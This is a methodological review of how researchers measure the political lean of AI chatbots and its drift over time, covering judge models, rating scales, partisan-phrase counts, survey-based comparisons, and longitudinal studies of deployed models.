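In *Semantic Scaling*, Burnham (2023) uses a language model to decide whether each text entails opinions from a list written by the researcher. This is a narrower question than where a text stands from left to right. A text entails a statement if a human reader would conclude from the text that the statement is true. For example, the headline "I'm Joining the Republican Party. Here's Why." entails the statement "The author of this text supports Republicans".

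The researcher then counts how often each author expresses each opinion and estimates the authors' positions from the counts:

x(i, j) ~ Binomial(y(i), p(i, j)), where logit p(i, j) = δ(j) + α(j) × θ(i).

Here x(i, j) is the number of texts in which author i expresses opinion j, and y(i) is the total number of texts by that author. The probability p(i, j) depends on how common the opinion is, δ(j), on how strongly it depends on ideology, α(j), and on the author's position, θ(i). This model is close to Wordfish, with opinions in place of words, but the researcher chooses the opinions and so knows what the scale measures.

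Burnham tested the method on 433 members of Congress, using 425,028 tweets and newsletter sentences. The estimates correlated at 0.95 with positions based on roll-call votes. As with partisan phrases, the gap between the parties probably accounts for much of that correlation.

Semantic Scaling's estimates for 10,000 Twitter users correlated at 0.90 with Tweetscores, a measure based on which accounts people follow. A research assistant then read tweets by the 100 users on whom the two measures disagreed most. The assistant's judgments correlated at 0.75 with Semantic Scaling and 0.18 with Tweetscores. This result is encouraging for Semantic Scaling, though it rests on one reader.

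Much of the information came from opinions about politicians and parties. A scale built only from those opinions correlated at 0.90 with Tweetscores, while one built only from policy opinions correlated at 0.82. A study of stance should use the policy scale, because otherwise a chatbot that became more polite about Donald Trump could seem to have changed its positions on policy.

The formula can also let topic affect the score. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers concern guns, with 8 for stricter control and 2 against. Later, 40 of 100 concern guns, with 32 for and 8 against. Both times, 80 percent of the gun answers favor stricter control. But the standard formula divides by all 100 answers, so support rises from 8 to 32 percent and opposition from 2 to 8 percent, and the two increases may not cancel out. Burnham chose the standard formula because the subjects people raise may reveal their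 ideology, but mentions the alternative of dividing by the number of texts on the topic. The alternative is better for chatbots because their users choose the topics.

### Comparing texts in pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two texts is further left than to give each a score. Wu and colleagues applied this idea by asking language models which of two named senators was more liberal. O'Hagan and Schein report in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2024) that the resulting positions correlated highly with established measures.

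A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such choices into positions:

P(i beats j) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(i)) + exp(z(j))],

where z is a text's position. If the judge picks text i over text j three times out of four, their positions differ by log 3, or about 1.1.

For humans, comparisons are usually more reliable than direct ratings. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this also holds for language models. It compares the models' results on three qualities that vary by degree, none of them left–right position, with positions based on human comparisons. The table shows rank correlations for one of the larger models, Qwen 2.5 72B, with five examples in the prompt.

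| Quality | Direct scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration in survey answers | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Negativity of campaign advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Grandstanding in congressional hearings | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Direct scoring did at least as well as pairwise comparison, but only after a correction. Models that score text tend to bunch their scores on a few numbers. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Licht and colleagues therefore averaged all the numbers on the scale, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it.

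Bunching can badly distort a measure of change. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 60 percent to a score of 4 and 40 percent to a score of 5, and for the next version's answer the probabilities are 45 and 55 percent. The judge's reported score jumps from 4 to 5, while the weighted average rises only from 4.4 to 4.55. Using the weighted average does little for models that put nearly all the probability on one number, as Llama 3.3 70B did, and the providers of many commercial models don't release enough of the probabilities to calculate it.

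Pairwise comparison is also useful for measuring drift because a researcher can show a judge a model's old and new answers to the same question and ask which is further left. If nothing has changed, the judge should pick each version about half the time. The researcher should present every pair in both orders because judges can favor whichever text comes first or last.

### What judge models repair, and what they don't

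Judge models should avoid the most obvious defects of word counts. They can distinguish "voted for tax relief" from "voted against tax relief", which word counts can reduce to the same phrase. When asked what the author supports, they can separate the author's view from an opponent's phrase that the author quotes. They can also use context. Burnham gives the example "What do y'all think about Biden?", which expresses no opinion. A word-count method might still treat it as hostile, because "y'all" is common in the American South, where Biden is less popular.

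The validations so far mostly report overall agreement, which would barely fall if a judge occasionally misread a quotation. A drift study needs to test specifically how the judge handles quotations, because a new version of a chatbot might quote opponents far more often than the old one.

Judges can still confuse topic with stance. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, instructed their judges not to infer political leaning from the topic alone. This is sensible, but judges may not follow the instruction. A judge may also mistake a hedged answer for a moderate one. No judge can prevent a composition effect if the researcher averages scores across a changing mix of questions.

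### How the rating scale changes the score

The choice of scale affects the results. Jo and colleagues had five recent models score the same texts on 16 scales, which varied in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed decimals, and whether they used negative numbers. The texts included 1,700 sentences from US news articles scored for political leaning, film reviews scored for sentiment, and online comments scored for toxicity.

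After converting all scores to a 0-to-1 range, the researchers compared scales that differed in only one feature. Changing that feature moved a text's score by about 0.10 on average and put about 20 percent of texts in a different third of the scale. For political leaning, 13 to 15 percent of texts switched between left, neutral and right.

Some of this change is due to rounding, since a slightly left-leaning sentence can score −0.3 if decimals are allowed but must score −1 or 0 on a three-point scale of whole numbers. Chance may also contribute, because the researchers ran the open models at settings that allow random variation. The 0.10 is an average of absolute changes, so movements to the left and right could partly cancel out in a drift estimate. Even so, a researcher who changed the scale between two measurements could not distinguish the effect of that change from real drift.

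Jo and colleagues gave the judges a rubric that divided political leaning into five parts, such as economic policy and social values, but the scores remained just as sensitive to the scale. Having the models reason for longer before answering helped only slightly.

Some scales still work better than others. Benoit and colleagues got systematically better results from a seven-point scale with a description of each point than from an 11-point scale with descriptions only at the ends. It is probably best to choose a well-described scale, keep it fixed, and check whether the main finding holds on another one.

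### When the judge has a lean of its own

Judge models express political preferences too. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between US policy proposals and placed the models on a line with simulated politicians. Joe Biden was at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7, while GPT-5.5 was at −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 at −5.0 and Grok 4.3 at +3.0. It would be risky to assume that such preferences never affect a model's scores, although a model with left-wing preferences can still read a text accurately, as a left-wing political scientist can.

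Judges differ in how they score the same text. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj 2026) used asking and averaging to score manifestos from the 2024 European elections on the environment. For the 25 parties that could be compared with an expert survey, the rank correlations with the expert scores were 0.82 for environmental protection and 0.86 for climate change. Yet all three judges placed the parties further toward the green end than the experts did. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average difference on environmental protection was 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.87 for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On climate change, it ranged from 0.51 to 1.12.

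Corti and Siraj think the main reason is that parties promise more than experts expect them to deliver. Benoit and colleagues' study supports this, since hand-coded data also placed manifestos in greener positions than the experts did. But promises can't explain why the judges differ from one another, because all three scored the same sentences.

The models also differed in which sentences they treated as relevant. GPT-4o classified only about 4 percent of the sentences as about the environment or climate, compared with 23 percent for Claude and 25 percent for Gemini. Their average scores for the same text can therefore be based on quite different parts of it.

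A constant bias in the scoring model cancels out when a researcher compares two versions of a chatbot, but a change of scoring model between the versions can look like drift. Replacing Claude with GPT-4o halfway through a study would have made these parties look 0.39 points more supportive of environmental protection, even if their manifestos had stayed the same.

### Judges that rate their own answers

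A judge might also prefer text that resembles its own. Phan and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because four models judged sets of answers that included their own. The scores, from 0 to 100 percent, measure how even-handed a model's wording is on matched left-wing and right-wing subjects. Each column shows one judge's scores.

| Answers by | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
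|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 26.8 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 37.9 | 44.4 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 33.1 | 44.8 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 | 29.8 |

With Gemini as the judge, Gemini's answers scored 11.1 points higher than GPT-5.5's, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 points higher with the other three judges. Gemini's lead over Claude and DeepSeek was also largest when Gemini was the judge. Claude and DeepSeek showed little or no preference for their own answers on this measure. On a separate measure of helpfulness, however, DeepSeek scored its own answers 11.9 points higher than GPT-5.5's, compared with 2.5 to 4.9 points for the other judges.

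This pattern is consistent with self-preference in some judges, though Gemini may apply a standard of fairness that its own answers happen to meet. Either way, using a judge from a different company than the chatbot is an easy precaution, and using several judges is better. A model that Phan and colleagues had trained ranked first under every judge. They describe the whole ranking as the same under every judge, but GPT-5.5 ranked third among the six commercial models on this measure under three judges and last under Gemini.

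### Recognizing the author

When a language model can identify who wrote a text, it might score the author's reputation instead of the argument. Language models contain enough information about politicians to do this. O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-3.5 to place US senators on an ideological scale without giving it any of their speeches or votes, and its answers correlated highly with positions based on roll-call votes.

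Benoit and colleagues tested whether party names affected the scores by removing them from their summaries, slightly under half of which contained any. GPT-4o's new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones, so the names made almost no difference at the scoring stage. The test didn't cover the earlier stage, when the models read the full manifestos with the names included. Corti and Siraj labeled each batch of sentences with the party's name and told the judges to ignore it. They plan to repeat the study without the labels.

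The same problem could arise if a judge identified an answer as Grok's or Claude's. Researchers can remove model names and hide which version is newer, but a recognizable writing style is harder to hide.

### When the judge changes during the study

Benoit and colleagues repeated their whole analysis after three months, using the latest versions of the same three commercial models. The old and new scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 on four issues, 0.92 on the environment and 0.69 on decentralization. These correlations are excellent for ranking parties on most issues.

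This result is less reassuring for measuring drift, because the correlations would be the same if the updated judges had scored every manifesto half a point further right. The researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, which such shifts do lower, and it was typically 0.90 or higher on four of the issues. But alpha isn't very sensitive to these shifts either, because manifestos differ so much from one another. If their scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, a half-point shift would reduce alpha only from 1 to about 0.96. On a scale from −1 to +1, that shift equals 0.17, which could easily be larger than the drift a researcher hopes to detect.

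To keep a judge's errors from changing over time, researchers can save every answer and score the old and new ones together with the same judge. They can also download an open-weight model and keep it unchanged. In the replication by Benoit and colleagues, results from three such models correlated at about 0.95 with those from the commercial models. Researchers can also train a small judge on human comparisons. Licht and colleagues found that 2,000 compared pairs were enough for a small model to match or beat almost all of the larger models they prompted directly. An unchanged judge still makes errors, and correcting them requires human labels.

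### Anchor answers in the prompt

Wordscores defined its scale with reference texts, and some judge prompts do the same. O'Hagan and Schein gave a model a list of senators with their positions and asked it to write policy statements for a politician at a chosen point on the scale. A second model, given the same list, then scored the statements. Across 18 issues, the scores agreed surprisingly well with the intended positions. This is a useful test on AI-written text, but two models with the same political stereotypes could agree and both be wrong.

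Phan and colleagues used whole answers as anchors. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin. A judge model saw both and scored a new answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as balanced. The researchers used these scores to train a small open model, Qwen3-14B, rewarding it for answers that were balanced and helpful.

This resembles using separate Wordscores reference texts for each question. Both anchors discuss the same topic and come from the same model, so they are likely to share a style. The anchors also give the scores a concrete meaning, which might make them easier to compare across judges.

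Poor anchors distort the scale, as poor reference texts do. If the right-wing anchor is too mild, an answer halfway between the two anchors will lean left, but the judge will rate it as balanced. When Phan and colleagues tested four models as possible anchor writers, at least 97 percent of the pairs from Gemini, Claude and Grok were different enough to use, compared with 45 percent of those from GPT-5.5. Replacing anchors or reference texts during a study would also move the scale.

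These anchors also differ mainly in framing, so an answer could move toward the right-wing anchor without changing the policy it supports. To measure stance, a researcher would need anchors that argue openly for and against the same proposal.

### Developers' own bias evaluations

AI companies use judges with rubrics to check their own models. Phan and colleagues describe two such evaluations. OpenAI's, published in October 2025, scores individual answers for five kinds of bias. Anthropic's, published in November 2025, sends a model matched requests from opposing political sides, and the judge decides whether the model treated them alike, by helping with both or declining both. The evaluation separately measures how often the model refuses and how often it volunteers opposing views. Anthropic has made the questions public, so others can run the same test.

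Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test on newer models. The table shows the results alongside the policy preferences described earlier, for which negative numbers mean preferences closer to those of Democratic politicians.

| Model | Even-handedness | Policy preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | −8.1 |
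| Qwen3-14B after the training | 98% | −5.0 |

Anthropic's test for even-handedness measures whether a chatbot treats users equally. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have the same score on it but different policy preferences, so a chatbot could drift on policy without its score changing.

The 2026 study also builds on this approach with its own evaluation. It pairs 50 left-wing and right-wing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and uses five different prompts to have the model describe each as good, bad, right or wrong. One judge score measures whether the wording treats the two subjects alike, based on a list of 38 techniques such as selective hedging. Another measures whether the answers are helpful. Both scores are necessary because a model could appear fair by refusing to say anything useful about either side.

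Prompt wording greatly affected scores for even treatment. Grok 4.3 scored 7.2 percent when asked to "tell me how" good or bad something was and 47.2 percent when asked for a paragraph describing it.

Averaging the two scores can also hide changes in them. When Phan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 with the published system prompt from Anthropic's Claude app, its score for even treatment rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent and its score for helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent. The average barely changed, from 51.8 to 51.6 percent.

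## Comparisons of AI models' political text at one point in time

Several research groups have compared the politics of different AI models. Some counted partisan phrases, while others collected votes, writing samples or users' opinions. These comparisons also test the methods, because if two methods put the same models in a different order, they can't both be measuring one left–right position accurately.

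### Partisan phrases in AI text

Rozado studied AI models with the phrase-counting approach that Gentzkow and Shapiro had used on newspapers. He used the chi-squared statistic to choose 2,000 two-word phrases, 1,000 for each party, from speeches in Congress between 2010 and 2022. He left out phrases that rarely appear in The New York Times, as well as the 100 that appear there most often.

He then had 28 models write about American politics. Each model answered 30 prompts on each of 27 policy topics. One prompt, for example, was to discuss how the US could refine its immigration policies. Each model also wrote 15 comments on each of 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, judges and journalists. Each model therefore produced 810 texts about policy and 4,350 about people, so the phrase scores may depend more on how a model describes public figures than on what it recommends.

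Rozado compared the mix of phrases in each model's text with the mix in each party's speeches. He used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) × log₂[P(w) / M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) × log₂[Q(w) / M(w)],

where P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of phrase w in the two sets of text, M(w) is the average of those shares, and the sums run over all the phrases. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no phrases in common. A model's score is

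JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans),

which is negative if the model's phrases are closer to those of Democrats.

Suppose there are only two phrases, "minimum wage" and "border security". Democrats use "minimum wage" 75 percent of the time and Republicans 25 percent. A model that uses it 60 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.019 from the Democrats and 0.093 from the Republicans, and its score is the difference, −0.074. If the next version writes more about the border and uses both phrases equally often, its score rises to 0, so a change in topic also changes the score.

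All 20 conversational models were closer to the Democrats. Six base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, leaned the same way but much less. Rozado also tested two models with extra training on politically one-sided text. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, but RightwingGPT leaned only slightly Republican.

### Does a test on news carry over to AI text?

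The main evidence for this measure is its correlation of 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of 48 news outlets. But outlets choose what to cover, and one that runs many stories about illegal immigration will use Republican phrases often, which helps the measure separate it from other outlets. Rozado gave every model the same topics, so much of that information is missing from the AI text. The outlets also ranged from left to right, whereas the conversational models were all on one side. A measure that separates left-wing outlets from right-wing ones may not reliably rank models that are close together.

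Another of Rozado's measures also points to a left lean. He had GPT-4o mini label the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and it rated those of every conversational model as mostly left-leaning. However, this measure is not fully independent because it used some of the same texts, and asking models to refine government policy may itself prompt proposals for new programs.

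The labels also suggest that the phrase measure understates how right-leaning RightwingGPT is, since the model's recommendations mostly matched its intended politics. Rozado writes that its score may be weak because LeftwingGPT is more extreme or because Democratic phrases are more common in everyday language. The fixed topics could also contribute. "Affordable care" is one of the Democratic phrases, so a model that recommends repealing the Affordable Care Act uses Democratic language when it names the law.

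The phrase score may not respond equally to moves in each direction. If a chatbot moved from the left to the right, its score might stop near the center.

### Partisan phrases in short comments

Phrase counts work less well on short texts. Wang and colleagues used their updated phrase list to score 6.9 million Reddit posts and comments, some of them probably written with ChatGPT's help. The comments averaged 34 words, and at least half of all scores were zero.

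To check the measure, Wang and colleagues compared it with seven programs that use language models to classify political text. The correlations were positive but ranged only from about 0.001 to 0.03, which they describe as modest. Even the best of these classifiers explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in the phrase scores. The correlations were statistically significant, but almost any correlation would be with 6.9 million texts. This is very weak support for the phrase measure, though the correlations may be low partly because developers had trained some of the classifiers on news articles or speeches.

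Averaging millions of comments can reveal a shift because random errors cancel out. Wang and colleagues compared the months around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They estimated that the release moved comments by liberal authors 0.0030 to the left and comments by conservative authors 0.0026 to the right, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Systematic errors do not cancel out, though, and the study's design may have introduced one, regression to the mean. Wang and colleagues classified authors as liberal or conservative by their average score from June to the start of December 2021, which includes the first half of the comparison year. Someone who happened to use a few Democratic phrases that fall would count as liberal and would probably score closer to the middle afterward.

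The results fit this explanation. The table shows how the average scores changed after November in each year, according to the study's regression.

| Authors | Comparison year | Year of ChatGPT's release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Almost all of the reported polarization comes from authors moving toward the middle in the comparison year. Authors moved very little after ChatGPT's release. The study's tests of other explanations, such as the 2022 midterm elections, support its conclusion, but these figures make it doubtful. Researchers could make the same mistake with chatbots. If they sort chatbots into left and right by one month's noisy scores, both groups will tend to move toward the center the next month.

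### Votes in Congress and answers to surveys

Asking a model to vote avoids the need to interpret its language. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, 43 models each pretended to be a member of the House of Representatives and voted on 1,221 measures Congress had considered since 2007. The researchers placed the models alongside 1,327 real legislators using W-NOMINATE, a standard method that puts people who often vote alike close together.

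On the main dimension, which separates the two parties, the models were spread across nearly the whole gap between them. On a second dimension, usually associated with civil rights, most models were more liberal than the typical Democrat.

The models looked much more left-wing when they answered 46 questions from a survey of American voters. Every model was on the Democratic side, and some, including GPT-4o, were further left than the average voter who identified as a strong Democrat.

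The choice of comparison group may explain part of this contrast, because members of Congress follow party lines more consistently than voters do. But it can't easily explain why some models changed rank. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the congressional votes and among the most liberal on the survey, while the reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE. Chance is also unlikely to explain this, since most models gave nearly identical answers when the researchers repeated the prompts. Researchers who used votes one year and survey questions the next could conclude that GLM 5 Turbo had moved sharply left, even if the model hadn't changed.

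A model's average position also hides large differences between issues. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Adding more questions about policing would therefore make its average more conservative even if the model stayed the same, which is a composition effect.

The survey results agree with Rozado's on base models. In three model families, the base versions were mostly near the center, and the versions trained to follow instructions were 1.0 to 3.4 points further left on a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The researchers dropped a fourth family because its base version always chose whichever answer came first. Such behavior can make base models hard to measure, so a position near the center may partly reflect noise.

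### Principles and concrete proposals

In Barmettler's Swiss study, the results differed widely between two methods. On the questionnaire, the eight models tested both ways agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the 48 referendum proposals they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

Models further left on the questionnaire did not tend to be further left on the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, but with only eight models, this estimate is very uncertain.

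Barmettler suggests that aversion to change could explain the gap, because left-wing parties more often recommend voting for change. The switch from a four-point scale to a yes-or-no vote probably reduced overall agreement too, but Barmettler argues that it couldn't have reversed the order of the parties.

Language strongly affected how some models voted. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four of Switzerland's national languages on 98 percent of the proposals, compared with 50 percent for Mistral Large. Mistral Large voted yes 17 percent of the time in German and 82 percent in Romansh, though it declined to answer 42 percent of the Romansh questions.

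### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI models respond to requests for writing help on issues in the 2026 Swedish election. The study combined 107 issues, most of them from Swedish voting-advice websites, with 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces, speeches and social media posts. Each request had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models produced about 148,000 texts.

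A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers converted these labels to numbers from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each issue. They have prepared a sample of 540 texts for human coders but have not yet completed that check.

In response to neutral requests, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions across the 107 issues. GPT was balanced more often, producing mostly neutral texts on 77 of them. Grok differed most in which proposals it favored.

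| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

Grok was more conservative on all three proposals. A tendency to agree with any proposal would not explain this, because the conservative answer is yes on two of them and no on the third. This is good evidence that Grok's stance differs on these issues.

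The models' overall positions are harder to interpret. In response to the neutral requests, no model argued mainly against any of the 107 proposals, although the list included both adopting the euro and leaving the European Union. This may be due to how the requests were worded. The paper's example of a neutral request, an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", is already worded in favor of adoption.

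The length limit could also have made the answers look one-sided. Each model could write up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), but one task asked for 1,000 words, which would usually take more than 1,024 tokens in Swedish. If an essay gives the arguments in favor first, the limit may cut off the arguments against. A later version of a model could then seem to have shifted ideologically because it wrote longer introductions.

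Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) simplifies the paper's findings. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The distance measure also makes models look closer to parties with mild views. The voting-advice websites gave each party a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every issue, never 0. A perfectly balanced model, with a position of 0 on every issue, would therefore be 1 point from a party that always took mild positions and 2 points from one that always took strong positions, whether the parties were on the left or the right. A model could appear to move toward a party with mild views just by becoming more neutral.

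### Slant as users see it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people to judge the models instead. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared answers head to head without knowing which model wrote each one.

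Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. This agreement makes the result less likely to reflect only Republican suspicion of technology companies.

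User ratings most directly measure how an answer comes across, which can differ from its stance. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users saw less slant, and the answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Some of these answers also presented arguments from both sides, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the cautious tone.

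The ratings also depend on who gives them. Republicans perceived more left-wing slant than Democrats did, so adding Republicans to the sample would make the same answers seem further left. The ratings of a saved answer could also change if public opinion shifts.

Judge models can't simply replace these users. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall reports that language models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

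### Agreement on direction, disagreement on rank

Phrase counts, a judge model's labels, survey answers and user ratings mostly show that models lean left when they write about American policy or answer questions on it. Because these methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. For example, a model's choice of topics can affect its phrase score but not its answer to a fixed survey question.

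The lean is weaker or absent in the congressional votes, the Swiss referendums and the Swedish writing tasks. The country studied may matter as well as the method, since Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

The methods' results differ much more on which models lean furthest. Rozado ranked 20 conversational models by combining his phrase scores with the judge's labels, the models' sentiment toward public figures and three political tests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked as the most left-leaning, but users in the other study rated Google's models as the least slanted. The two studies may have tested different versions, and one company's models can vary widely. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B was the least left-leaning model in Rozado's ranking.

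Results for Grok vary even more.

| Source | Method | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Four measures combined | Second-least left-leaning of 20 models |
| Harrison | User ratings, published in May 2025 | xAI's models second-most left-leaning of eight companies |
| *AI’s Political Architecture* | User ratings, late summer 2025 | Most left-leaning of the major models |
| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* | American survey questions | Most conservative on average |
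| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish writing tasks, summer 2026 | More conservative than the other five models on migration, crime and gender |

### Why these results can't show drift

These studies can't establish whether Grok moved left during 2025 and then right by 2026, as the table could suggest. They tested different versions of Grok with different questions, and in one case in a different language. The survey and congressional votes show that changing the method can move a model from one end of a ranking to the other, so a change of method could produce the whole pattern.

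The two rounds of user ratings used a similar method, but the table gives only Grok's rank. Grok could have risen from second to first without changing, if OpenAI's models became more balanced. Rozado standardized each measure against the other models in his study, so a model's combined score depends partly on which other models he included. The original rescaling of Wordscores has the same weakness.

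Two methods can show the same sources moving in opposite directions over time. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o's ratings to score the language of American news programs from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative). Between 2013–2016 and 2017–2020, MSNBC moved 11.8 points to the left and CNN 8.2 points to the left, while Fox News moved 6.3 points to the right. An earlier study measured the stations by their guests' campaign donations and found that all three moved right after the 2016 election. Both results could be correct, because a station can invite more conservative guests and criticize them more harshly.

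Repeating a method on the same chatbot can also be difficult. Bruinsma and colleagues accessed OpenAI's model under the name "GPT Chat Latest", which can later refer to a different model. They therefore recorded the exact identifiers and dates, but a provider may no longer offer the old version when someone wants to retest it.

Barmettler made one comparison over time with a fixed questionnaire. Of 12 pairs of models, six moved left and six moved right, so there was no sign of a general trend. But the test was weak, because a test with 12 pairs would detect a trend only about 39 percent of the time even if each pair had a 75 percent chance of moving in the direction of the trend. The even split also doesn't mean that individual models' positions were stable.

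## Studies that track deployed models over weeks and versions

In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 political topics and were based on real changes in regulation.

The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right over time. The size of the shift varied by topic and model, and the shift often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also hedged more as the weeks went by.

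### A move to the right, or more hedging?

These two results could have the same cause. If the scoring method scores hedged answers as moderate, a left-leaning model that hedges more will appear to drift right.

Researchers can test whether hedging explains the rightward shift by looking separately at answers that started on the right. Hedging should have moved those answers left, toward the center, while a real conservative shift in the models should have left them in place or moved them further right.

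Shifts can also coincide with new releases by chance. Suppose a company released six versions in 36 weeks, and a shift counts as coinciding with a release if it happens in the same week or the week before or after. These windows could cover 18 weeks, so about half of all shifts would coincide with a release even if releases had no effect. The link with releases would be more convincing if answers changed more in release weeks than in other weeks.

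*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) compares model versions directly instead of following them week by week. The researchers gave political questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using several prompts, and collected 4,000 answers. The newer models appeared less left-leaning.

The framework identifies each model by a dated name, so that later researchers know which release was tested. It uses statistical tests to estimate how far each version leans and how much the versions differ. It also checks whether results agree across questionnaires and whether they change when the model is told to play a role, such as that of a conservative.

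This is a sound way to compare releases, but questionnaires still have the weaknesses described earlier. A newer model could look less left-leaning because it agrees with fewer propositions of any kind. The evidence for a general rightward trend is suggestive at best, and Barmettler's comparison of older and newer models does not support one.

### Why distance has no left or right

In the largest of these studies, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) followed 12 models from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each in 22 ways, for instance with "I am a Democrat" in front. They sent most of the resulting 12,606 prompts every day, but did not try to measure left–right position.

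To compare so many different answers, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its meaning. Their embeddings had 384 numbers. For each question, they averaged a model's embeddings over the whole period and calculated how far each day's answer was from that average:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

where u is the day's embedding, v is the average one, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

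A simplified example shows why distance from a model's average answer can't measure ideological drift. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for stance and one for everything else. A left-wing answer is (−0.6, 0.8) and a right-wing answer is (0.6, 0.8). If a model gives the left-wing answer for the first half of a study and the right-wing answer for the second half, the average is (0, 0.8), and both answers are at a cosine distance of 0.2 from it. A chart of this distance over time would be flat even though the model had changed sides.

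If the model changes sides a third of the way through, the distance falls from 0.37 to 0.08. The chart now shows a clear step, but it would look identical if the model had moved from right to left. In a real embedding, none of the 384 numbers is labeled "stance", so a change in topic or style can produce the same step. To find a political direction, a researcher would need to add texts with known positions, as in Wordscores.

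Cen and colleagues found sudden steps on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The last coincided with OpenAI replacing the version behind the name GPT-4o, which clearly explains it. The September 3 step is harder to explain because it affected several Claude and GPT models at once. Two competing companies are unlikely to have updated several models on the same day, and the researchers had requested fixed, dated versions of two of the Claude models. The researchers may have changed something in their own software that day, since they recorded a new name for their Perplexity model from September 3.

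The answers behind the step changed in ways that had little to do with politics. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how men and women would vote and noted that Kamala Harris was not the Democratic nominee. Afterward, it still declined, but it apologized and said that the nominees were not confirmed. Small differences like these recurred across many questions, which made the step easy to detect.

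### How much answers vary without drift

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured how much chatbots' answers vary within a day and over a month. Twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by US presidents, from Barack Obama to Donald Trump's second term. He used the ordinary chat apps of Mistral, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, with three different settings or models for Claude.

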